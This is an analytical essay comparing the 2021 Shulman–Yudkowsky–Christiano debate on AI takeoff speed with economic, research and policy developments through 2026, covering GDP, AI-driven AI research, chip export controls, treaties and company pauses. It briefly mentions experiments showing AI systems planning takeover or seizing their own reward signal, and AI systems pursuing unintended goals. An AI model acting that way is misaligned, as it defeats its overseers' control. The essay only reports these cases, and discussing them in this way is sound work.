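All of this assumes that AI can be worse than people and still worth paying for. Shulman drew part of his confidence from animal brains. If human intelligence comes mostly from more neurons and more experience, AI should pass through many useful stages as companies train larger models. Elephants and other large animals are a problem for that theory, and Shulman suggested that they benefit less from intelligence. Among people, test scores correlate with job performance at 0.6 or more for doctors and scientists, but at perhaps 0.2 for simple manual work. He supposed the correlation would be 0.05 or 0.1 for an animal without hands that grazes or filters plankton, making the benefit four to ten times smaller. But elephants weigh 40 times as much as people and orcas over 60 times. Energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of weight,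 so their energy budgets are about 16 and 22 times ours. A brain of a given size therefore uses a much smaller share of their energy, which more than makes up for the smaller benefit. He admitted he did not find the explanation fully satisfying.

He had better evidence on how brains are built. Among rodents, a species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 40 times heavier, but among primates the brain is only about 13 times heavier. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has over three times as many neurons in its cortex as a capybara's 76-gram brain. Signals also travel shorter distances in a dense brain, so it can think faster. Primates and birds may therefore owe their intelligence to better hardware rather than a new algorithm. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from only a few lines of animals.

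The next morning, in the transcript that follows his dialogue with Yudkowsky, he gave a more general argument. Bensinger had asked why the history of ships and bridges should tell anyone whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists. Shulman's reply, in steps, was:

1. People have explored a vast range of technologies, including computer science, and very large jumps are rare, because thousands or millions of people each contribute a little.
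2. AI that improves AI hardware and software can make progress accelerate wildly without any such jump.
3. Yudkowsky's picture adds an enormous algorithmic leap, with no weaker version before it, at exactly the time this acceleration gets going.
4. The leap is a "separate, additional miracle", so a forecast that includes it loses a lot of probability.

To illustrate the size of the penalty with made-up numbers, suppose a leap that large happens once a century in a field like AI, and ordinary progress takes ten years to get from useful AI to human-level AI. The chance of a leap during those ten years would then be about 10 percent.

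The third step is the weakest. Yudkowsky thinks the leap causes the explosion, as one more layer of uranium starts a chain reaction, so the fact that they coincide needs no separate explanation. Shulman's point about rarity is still a good one. He allowed that AI would be somewhat more likely to cross any given milestone during a lucky jump, such as the switch to graphics chips around AlexNet, but thought most milestones would fall at ordinary times.

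Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong. He imagined Shulman and Christiano at the dawn of the hominids, measuring how high various species fly to estimate whether one would ever leave the atmosphere. Cotra defended the method, saying the data on ships and bridges have a narrower use, which is to estimate how often people who are trying hard to improve something find a sudden large improvement. That is a fair use of the data if AI research resembles those efforts.

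Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the chimpanzee. In his commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, he wrote that chimps have at least 95 percent of our brain technology but less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. He asked where one could find an ape that could learn to drive with only ten times as many accidents as a person. He told Shulman that AI might well reach chimp level first, but that "chimps are not very valuable" and full AGI would compound very quickly. Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimps useful, while companies try to make every model useful. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still turned something like a chimp into a builder of nuclear plants with only a few genetic changes, so a small change can make some designs vastly more capable.

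Yudkowsky may be right about such designs and still wrong about the value of the AI systems that come before them. It is now fairly clear that these earlier systems are valuable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and some pay for them. They got there with the advantage Shulman named, since a language model has read more than a person could in thousands of years.

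Yudkowsky's other example was the Wright brothers' airplane of 1903. He wrote, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." The plane needed no new kind of steel, and he thought nobody could have predicted it by looking for profitable vehicles that almost flew. He expected AGI to arrive in the same way, on a particular day. Cotra answered that, on Christiano's view, inventions first appear as poor prototypes and change the world only after a lot of investment. On this view, AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, with something like AlexNet.

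The history of aviation supports Cotra here. The first flight lasted 12 seconds, and airlines could not reliably make money from passengers alone until the DC-3 entered service in 1936. The Wright Flyer is a good example of a surprising invention, but not of one with a sudden economic impact. Yudkowsky's case for sudden impact depends on a machine that can build a better machine, which an airplane cannot do.

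Rohin Shah noted that morning that both camps extrapolate trends. He said they also agreed that choosing the trend takes a lot of intuition, and that one can foresee a break when something underlying the trend changes. In his example of world output, one forecaster extends recent growth of 3 percent a year, which doubles output every 23 years, while another extends the tendency of growth to speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) recounts the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling and then a one-year doubling extends this longer trend, so both he and Yudkowsky could claim to be following history.

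### Output, productivity and revenue through 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). A month earlier, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had put growth at 3.4 percent in the third quarter and 2.2 percent in the second. Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). One strong quarter is well within the normal range, and the 0.9-point revision alone was large enough to hide a modest effect of AI.

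Spending on AI accounts for part of the growth. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports from the first estimate that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. Much of that equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so Econbrowser calls the net contribution more modest. It is also not the kind of contribution that would support Shulman's argument, because building a data center raises GDP whether or not its computers ever do useful work.

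Productivity is a better measure of that work. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since 1947 and above the 1.5 percent a year of 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but at 0.3 percent in manufacturing, the largest industry on Shulman's list, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

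These figures match Yudkowsky's prediction, but they count against the other two men only if AGI is close, which it may be. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If world output starts to double within a year at the end of 2028, Christiano's four-year doubling would have to run from the end of 2024. Output grew by roughly 6 percent in total over the first two of those years, so it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the other two. His forecast would almost certainly fail on that schedule, unless factories lag so far behind AGI that the one-year doubling comes much later.

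Shulman's leak shows up clearly in the revenue of AI companies. OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of AI companies' revenue at about threefold a year, though the rate was very different at some, such as Anthropic. Twenty billion dollars is less than 0.02 percent of world output. But neither revenue nor GDP includes what users gain beyond the price they pay. Brynjolfsson and others, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up chatbots, and estimated that users' gain was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

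Threefold annual growth in AI's output is close to the boundary between Christiano's forecast and Yudkowsky's. Suppose AI's output triples every year and adds to an economy that otherwise grows by 3 percent a year. World output then starts to double within a year when AI produces nearly as much as everything else combined. In the four years before that, total output grows by about 6, 10, 23 and 52 percent, which multiplies it by 2.2. The four-year doubling therefore comes first, as Christiano forecast, but only narrowly. If AI's output grew more than about 3.2-fold a year, the one-year doubling would come first.

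AI makes up only a little over 1 percent of this imaginary economy four years before the turning point, so economic statistics would look normal until about then. The example is crude because some AI revenue replaces other spending and no industry keeps tripling forever. But it shows how AI companies can grow very fast for years while GDP growth looks ordinary.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

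An explosion within a year of AGI requires AI to improve AI, and researchers have begun to measure this effect. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong it must be for progress to speed up by itself, without more people or chips. They measure AI's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. They estimate from past data that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Progress therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double effective research effort, which works out to about 15 percent per point.

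Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent a point. It is based on the 16 points that Claude models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on reports from Anthropic's engineers that a model of this period made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent a point. All these figures are people's own estimates of their speed and can be badly wrong, but they are rising.

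The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume this number is 1, while Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At 1.2 the threshold falls to about 13 percent per point, and at 1.9 to about 8 percent, which the fourfold speed-up would already pass. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

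Chan and colleagues also estimate that if AI research were fully automated, the returns stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Under the usual formula for such growth, in which the pace rises as a power of the level AI has already reached, those 18 months would contain nearly four years of progress at today's pace, and the pace would become infinite about two months later. Shulman's "less than a year" is faster than this, though not by much given how uncertain the returns are. He also did not equate AGI with the automation of AI research, which could come earlier.

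Ord explains why the last two months would not go as the formula predicts. Each round of improvement takes time to train a model, test it and put it to work. He calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Christiano's series of doublings in six months, three months and so on assumes that it does. Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first year would bring three doublings, an eightfold gain, and every later year would bring four, a sixteenfold gain.

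That would still be an explosion in Shulman's sense. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if a system's rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, where A is its ability, the logarithm of its ability grows exponentially. He adds that the economists' models mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run, and so more plentiful, but leave out AI becoming more intelligent, which could make the real process faster.

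### Whether AI progress needs a growing economy

GDP growth could stay ordinary until the explosion only if AI can improve without much help from the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities that raise economic output. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI can practice on them quickly, while feedback from a hospital or a building site is slow and messy. In such a model, progress in AI research can accelerate without GDP accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues have probably come closer than other economists to formalizing Yudkowsky's view, although they expect the narrow gains to spill over into software, mathematics and perhaps much else.

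Their fuller model also includes the extra output that better AI produces, which pays for data and for chips, both to train models and to run research. Progress sustains itself if the strengths of all these feedback loops add up to more than 1. Their rough figures imply a strength of about 0.6 for the loop in which AI improves algorithms (9 percent, against the 15 percent it would need to sustain itself), so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. They leave the economic loops out of their estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly. There is also little direct evidence on how much a given improvement in AI raises GDP.

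According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. If they must, AI companies would have to keep spending more on chips. Chan and colleagues write that these companies already spend a larger fraction of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. A budget that started at 1 percent of GDP and tripled every year would exceed all of GDP in a little over four years. Long before then, AI would have to raise output a great deal or the spending would have to slow down. So if experiments must grow this way, a large economic effect would come before the explosion, as Christiano and Shulman expected.

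But at first the money can come from sources other than GDP growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can also mean a single AI company's revenue, and that investors fund most of these companies' spending in expectation of future returns. A company whose revenue triples can buy more chips even in a year when the economy grows by 2 percent, and investors who believe in AGI will lend against revenue that doesn't exist yet.

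## Whether governments and firms would hold AI back

Investors can speed AI up only as long as governments and companies let them. Governments and companies can limit how people use existing AI, as California did when it barred robotaxis from freeways, or they can limit the development of stronger AI. Limiting use keeps AI's effects out of GDP, so people get less warning before AGI arrives, while limiting development postpones AGI and gives existing AI more time to spread.

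Yudkowsky expected governments and firms to heavily restrict the use of AI but do almost nothing to restrain its development. Shulman expected restrictions on use to cost fairly little. He thought restraint on development was possible but hard to arrange, because rival countries would fear one another.

Yudkowsky expected governments to block houses but not AGI. These expectations are consistent because one planning office can stop a house, while stopping AGI requires every country able to build it to hold back. If twenty countries could build it and each had a 95 percent chance of keeping to a ban, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty would keep to it would be about 36 percent (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky predicted on 14 September 2021 that governments wouldn't prepare for AI's effects, coordinate around them or otherwise engage with them competently.

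### Restraint on use

In 2021 Shulman's case relied on friendly places to build factories and on companies' freedom to use AI internally. He also remarked that social media's role in politics was driving rules against AI, which weakens his case because it suggests that an industry free to use AI today may lose that freedom.

He made a stronger argument in June 2024, when Wiblin and Harris asked about rich countries that barely allow homes or power plants. In steps:

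1. Some government will permit the construction. The United Arab Emirates built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering investors a favorable place to work.
2. If the United States forgoes incomes of a million dollars a head, and the Emirates can multiply their own income a hundredfold by saying yes, they will say yes.
3. Stricter countries see the results, fear falling behind in wealth and military power, and loosen their rules.
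4. Cheap AI lawyers and advisers make the remaining paperwork easier to get through.

Shulman thought nuclear power, the usual example of a technology that regulators stifled, was a poor comparison for AI. France gets much of its electricity from reactors at low cost, but it can't ship that electricity to the whole world, and it was never ten times cheaper than power from fossil fuels. No country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. He said much the same of genetically modified crops. Nuclear weapons did change the balance of power, and every great power either built them or relied on the protection of an ally that had. Shulman expected AI to create some of the same military demand and far larger economic gains than reactors offered.

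A small haven matters much less until AI can run an economy without people. The Emirates produce about half a percent of world output, so if AI raised their output by half, world output would rise by about 0.25 percent. Even if they automated fully and their economy doubled every 1.2 years, as in Binder's estimate, they would need about nine years to add as much as the whole world produces today. In the years that Shulman and Yudkowsky were arguing about, the rules of the United States, China and Europe matter far more than those of any haven.

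Yudkowsky also expected companies to restrain themselves. He explained why on 4 October 2021, in a conversation with Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Ngo had argued that AI's impact should rise smoothly because people fill in for whatever AI can't yet do. Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill in, and said this was part of why he expected little effect on GDP. He thought weaker AI would allow industries in which humans did almost everything and AI did one thing, and that their owners would "pocket those economic rewards, go home, and not be more ambitious". He said he found it hard to understand why almost all chief executives were like this.

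Yudkowsky thought the law would limit how much weaker AI could raise GDP. Under looser laws, GDP could already double, and weaker AI might let it quadruple, but AI would not loosen the laws. He thought nobody would take on the construction industry, and probably fail, when they could more easily earn $36 billion from virtual girlfriends.

Yudkowsky's claim that executives are timid has to hold for nearly every company, because one ambitious newcomer is enough to change an industry that newcomers can enter. Alphabet funded driverless cars for over a decade before they earned much, so it was not just pursuing easy money. The claim is much more plausible where the law already keeps newcomers out, so in the industries that Shulman called open, it adds little to Yudkowsky's argument about regulation.

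### What weapons treaties achieved

The conversation of 4 October then turned to stopping AGI itself. Ngo hoped that governments would find better ways to control AI as they learned how it works. He said that people in the 1930s could not have planned controls on nuclear weapons, but could do so once they knew the details of uranium enrichment. Yudkowsky answered that countries had also learned a lot about biological weapons, but their treaties had failed. He cited Shulman, who then joined in to explain why.

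The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Shulman said the great powers left them out because they didn't care much about such weapons. The treaty also allowed "defensive" research, which he considered basically as bad as the offensive kind. The Soviet Union signed and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, and the United States could not be sure it existed. He said the nuclear and chemical treaties did have verification, and it worked.

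He was right about the difference, although "worked" is a bit generous. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that member states had declared, but Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, used sarin in 2017. Inspection was much less effective for weapons that governments hid. Shulman had also said on 25 September that the chemical ban depended on the weapons' low military value, and that states had used them since. AI is very useful to armies, so the chemical treaty is a weak precedent for banning it.

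Shulman thought governments would likely sign "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" and then all build AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

Ngo offered nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent. He said that if someone in the 1930s had described the next 80 years to Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky would have called the description insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well compared with history before 1946, but he attributed this to facts that don't carry over to AI. Many countries can't mine uranium, centrifuges stayed hard to build, and the few great powers didn't want the bomb to spread. Above all, bombs didn't produce "streams of gold" that grew as one turned up a dial, until the dial reached an unmarked point and the atmosphere caught fire.

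Yudkowsky would have been more cheerful about AGI if stronger AGI produced no more wealth than weaker AGI, if it consisted only of hardware, with no software that could keep getting more efficient, and if the button that destroyed the world were clearly labeled. Ngo objected that nuclear power does look like a steady source of wealth. Yudkowsky replied that reactors resemble narrow AI. Some designs help countries build bombs, and more reactors make more money, but no reactor has a hidden setting that ends the world.

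Much of this depends on there being no clear warning of how close the danger is. Ngo expected researchers to find more and more convincing examples of AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, and expected governments to respond as the evidence built up. If he was right, there would be at least some warning. People who expect gradual progress therefore have more reason to hope for restraint, which is one way the dispute about takeoff affects policy.

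### The exchange about the United States and China

Ngo had set out his ideas on 25 September in a document that the others annotated. To compare possible policies, he ranked past efforts by how much competent government power they took, though he called his placements "wild speculations". The bans on chemical and biological weapons were at the bottom and the Second World War was at the top. He placed COVID, nuclear nonproliferation, the International Space Station, climate policy and the Apollo program in between. Apollo cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak.

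| What the two countries would do | Ngo's comparison | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every other country from leading in AI | The bans on chemical and biological weapons | "Wholly false"; closer to the First World War |
| Enforce a ban on AI above some level of autonomy | The fight against climate change | No estimate |
| Build AGI together in good faith | The Apollo program | Strange to rank this as the hardest, since it needs nobody else's consent |

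Ngo supported the idea of a joint project with an example from history. Kennedy, and later Johnson, had offered the Soviet Union a joint mission to the Moon, and Khrushchev reportedly came close to accepting. That surprised Ngo, who had thought of the space race as a contest for prestige that only one side could win.

Yudkowsky objected that AI is easier and more profitable to build than chemical weapons. Chemical weapons had been easier to ban because people found them horrible and nobody profited from the equipment. An AI ban would mean closing profitable chip factories and computing clusters in countries allied with the United States, and those countries would be unlikely to sign a treaty that let America and China race ahead. He expected a ban to require credible threats of military action against former allies, and compared it to banning advanced metal forging so that nobody could get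 ahead in making airplanes. Yudkowsky wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would buy significant time, but that the world would end before governments came near making one.

Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical one, but disagreed that it would be like banning metal forging. People forge metal everywhere and cheaply, whereas a single supply chain makes all the most advanced chips. Controlling that supply chain would make a ban vastly easier if AGI needs far more computing than anyone used in 2021, but a ban would be much harder if AGI needs very little. He also suggested that the United States could reduce the conflict by sharing the technology with its allies, or at least by letting them station observers to check its compliance.

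Yudkowsky makes a good point about consent, since only two governments can refuse a deal between them, while dozens can refuse a worldwide ban. But he underrated how hard it is for two rivals to trust each other with the most powerful technology either has, as a joint project requires. Ngo ended up less hopeful than he began. He expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID, and thought this was too little for the policies on his list.

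### How much control over chips could achieve

On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that Shulman's argument had moved him somewhat. Because the most advanced chips all depend on ASML's machines, he thought controlling AI chips might require only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, rather than the Second. But he worried that this control wouldn't last, because other countries could copy the supply chain, perhaps with chips a generation or two behind. If the only way to stop them was to fire missiles at any new equivalent of ASML, the policy would again involve threatening allies.

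Shulman replied that China had already spent tens of billions of dollars on this and failed, although it had captured some of the market for older chips. He said a trillion dollars would give it a much better chance, but money alone can't buy unwritten know-how or supplier networks. Yudkowsky asked how long the Earth would take to replace part of ASML's staff if aliens seized them. Shulman included the company's suppliers, since one of its best machines has over 100,000 parts, and guessed that it would take more than two years but less than ten. Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

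Better software also makes government controls on AGI harder to maintain. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic progress over seven years had cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 44. Yudkowsky granted that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for those seven years if they controlled every training chip and if AGI's dangers were as clearly marked as a bomb's. He feared that after the next big change in methods, they would have to control individual graphics chips.

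If a dangerous system needs 44,000 chips when the lock begins, it will need 1,000 after seven years of such progress and about 23 after fourteen, few enough to fit in three ordinary servers. Shulman said in 2024 that language models had recently reached the same performance with 100 times less computation, so the lock might fail much sooner. Controlling chips can therefore delay such a system by years, and the value of the delay depends on what governments do in that time.

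### Why rivals might race or make a deal

In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that no major power wants AI to overthrow its government, so all of them would gain from slowing down together. He argued that competition is the only reason to rush an intelligence explosion through in a few months rather than a couple of years. If going slower removed a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, he said, taking one to three more years would be a clear win.

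Each government also fears what the other will do with a lead. Shulman told Wiblin that if a country's robots doubled twelve times in a year, a one-year head start would give it 4,096 times as many robots as its rival. It could use them to claim unused resources at sea and in space, and the gap would remain after the rival had caught up in technology. But the fear depends heavily on the doubling time. If output doubles every 1.2 years, Binder's figure for a fully automated economy, a one-year head start multiplies output by only 1.8, or by 2.5 if the doubling time is nine months. A lead of that size is dangerous for the rival, especially if it comes with better weapons, but it leaves the rival much more time to respond.

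Shulman thought rival governments would each hate to be militarily helpless more than they would enjoy dominating the other, and that this left "a lot of room for deals". If a government would gain w by dominating its rival and lose d if the rival dominated it, each side can expect (w − d)/2 from a race with even odds, which is a loss if d is larger than w. Both therefore prefer a deal to a race, even if AI itself is perfectly safe. The deal needs inspectors because a government that secretly kept racing while its rival held back could gain w.

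But each would like still more to cheat in secret and win. Suppose the rival notices with probability q, soon enough to bring back an even race. Cheating is then worth

(1 − q)·w + q·(w − d)/2

which is negative when q is greater than 2w/(w + d). If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, cheating stops paying once inspectors have a better than even chance of catching it. If losing is nine times as bad, a 20 percent chance is enough. Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. With no inspection at all, as in the biological weapons treaty, cheating always pays. Any risk of catastrophe from racing lowers the required q further, provided that both governments believe in the risk.

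That belief was Shulman's main concern. He told Patel that experiments showing AI systems planning to take over, or seizing control of their own reward signal, would make each government more cautious and lead it to expect more caution from the other, because both would be looking at the same evidence. He compared this with climate change, where decades of research produced a firm scientific consensus and then some action, though less than he thought best. An agreement could also weaken as safety improved. Once tests suggested a risk of 1 percent or 0.1 percent, people would round it to zero and go ahead, and the least cautious party would go first.

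He also expected the size of a country's lead to matter. A country one or two years ahead can put off building a robot army that might turn on it, but it is more likely to take the risk when rivals are close behind. He said the same of companies within months of one another and concluded that governments had to step in. He mentioned that the United States and its allies could adopt common rules barring companies from training models beyond a certain size without a government safety inspection. Even then, he warned, officials might use the threat of foreign competition to justify too low a standard, or might side with the wrong scientists.

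Rapid growth would make AI harder for governments to control. Shulman told Wiblin that governing an economic explosion on four- or five-year election cycles would be like having a prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today. To track the world's AI chips, governments would have to build a system and agree on its rules years before they needed it. Shulman had "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the maximum speed, but he doubted that it would hold growth back severely, since voters would want cures for the diseases killing them.

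### What governments have done since 2021

Governments did use the chip supply chain, but against each other. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands limited their own exports of such equipment. No one had to threaten an ally with missiles, so Shulman judged this lever more accurately than Yudkowsky did. But the request was far smaller than the one Yudkowsky had in mind, because Washington asked its allies to sell less to one rival, not to stop building AI. By 2024 Shulman cited the controls, along with American and Chinese subsidies for domestic chipmakers, as "chip nationalism" and a sign of the distrust that makes a deal harder.

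His guess about ASML has held up fairly well too. The Dutch government has kept the company's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of such a machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. That would be eleven years after the Dutch refusal, and China would have done it without most of the existing suppliers.

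In the same month, however, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China if the American government got 25 percent of the revenue. That share would give the government a financial reason to keep the sales going, which is a fairly literal form of Yudkowsky's stream of gold.

The European Union has delayed some of its limits on the use of AI. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for the first group by sixteen months, to December 2027, and for the second by twelve months, to August 2028. This fits Shulman's expectation better than Yudkowsky's, since the regulators had the rules ready and chose to wait. But the law remains,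 and the duties will apply to many services where AI deals directly with the public.

Diplomacy looks much like the unenforced statement that Shulman feared. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not bind anyone to act. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign even the general statement from the Paris summit, the second after Bletchley. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks are what could set it apart from earlier statements. It would resemble the chemical weapons treaty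 if inspectors can enter the companies and data centers of every member, and the biological weapons treaty if each country checks itself.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe a possible stronger deal. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. Kokotajlo's team presents this as what should happen, and governments have not yet agreed to anything close to it.

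Governments have still done more than Yudkowsky predicted in 2021. Britain set up a state institute that tests advanced models, and other countries followed. But Ngo's prediction of an effort on the scale of the COVID response looks much too high. Britain's institute began with £100 million, while Operation Warp Speed alone cost more than $10 billion.

### What companies have done

Companies have recently shown some restraint in building AI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment work. The company had gone public eleven days before the announcement, raising $81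 billion, so the delay can't have been easy to explain to investors.

Neither Shulman nor Yudkowsky had predicted a voluntary delay of this kind, but Shulman had expected to hear the kind of argument Amodei gave for going no further on both sides. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei also asked for laws blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, with mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license. This testing is close to the inspections Shulman described in 2023. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

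Shulman had doubts about voluntary pauses. In the second half of his 80,000 Hours interview, published in July 2024, he said that a pause does much more good late, when AI is automating its own improvement and having two years instead of two months could decide whether people make it safe. A voluntary pause early on might use up the willingness to pause later. He saw a stronger case for binding international controls near that point. Whether a six-week pause in late 2026 is early or late depends on how close AGI is. The delay has little downside either way, and other companies can keep training.

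Another of Anthropic's measures would matter more as progress speeds up. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The wait would add 8 percent to a generation that takes six months, but double one that takes two weeks. It would also limit the company to 26 generations a year, however fast its models became. That limit rules out the runaway growth that Ord analyzed, but only for a company that keeps to the rule, and the pressure to drop the rule would be greatest when it slowed the company most.

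AI companies might also choose not to release their models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the models could still write code and run experiments for their makers. Shulman expected AI's value to spread into the rest of the economy, but in this case little of it would, and GDP would look ordinary while AI research sped up. Yudkowsky expected that combination, although he thought regulators and unambitious executives would be the ones keeping AI out of the economy.

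## Signs that were meant to tell the views apart, and what has happened since

Ordinary GDP figures can't refute Christiano or Shulman yet, because neither gave a date for the faster growth he expected. From 21 to 24 September 2021, the participants therefore looked for earlier signs that would distinguish their views. They named about a dozen, which have now had five years to appear.

### Why they could not agree on a bet

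Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including the economic value of language models after two, five or ten years, test scores, robotics and wages. He was tired of hearing that reality surprises people who reason as he does, and thought anyone who believed this should be able to name the next surprise.

Yudkowsky couldn't name a sign that would tell the views apart. He claimed to know little about the years before the end, and for those years he used the same method as Christiano, which was to extend the trend or ask good forecasters, who would extend it themselves. In a logged discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he explained why a bet would fail to separate their views. He thought AI was taking less and less time to get from barely competent at a skill to better than any human, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. If somebody collected the data and found this pattern,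 he would say he had predicted it, but Christiano would extend the trend in the same data and make the same prediction.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the problem on 22 September. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of tests and betting on how many would show faster improvement over two or three years than the growth of the models implied. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected the same trouble, because he and Christiano would each look up how often such breaks had happened before and arrive at roughly the same number.

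Even a good set of tests would have provided little evidence for either view. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each of 20 tests a 20 percent chance of breaking upward and Christiano gave each a 10 percent chance. If 4 then broke upward, as Yudkowsky expected, that result would be only about 2.4 times as likely under his estimate as under Christiano's.

Shulman's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differ sharply only near the end, when, as Yudkowsky noted, bets can no longer be settled. So the two men asked which events would make each of them suspect that the other's forecast was right.

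### The olympiad bet and the Riemann hypothesis

A few months later, Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one bet, described in Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. It was about whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top mathematics contest for school students. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 percent. Christiano studied past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8 percent, according to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which quotes his terms from February 2022. He gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025.

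In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold threshold, with five problems out of six. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet and that the method was not specific to mathematics contests. The improvement was quick, since shortly before the contest Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* put the best general-purpose models at two problems out of six on a similar American contest.

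The two men had not made clear whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 olympiad or only by the end of that year, as Christiano admits in the same market's discussion, but the result met both conditions. The 4 percent event did not happen, and neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind's systems did solve problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which they did not solve.

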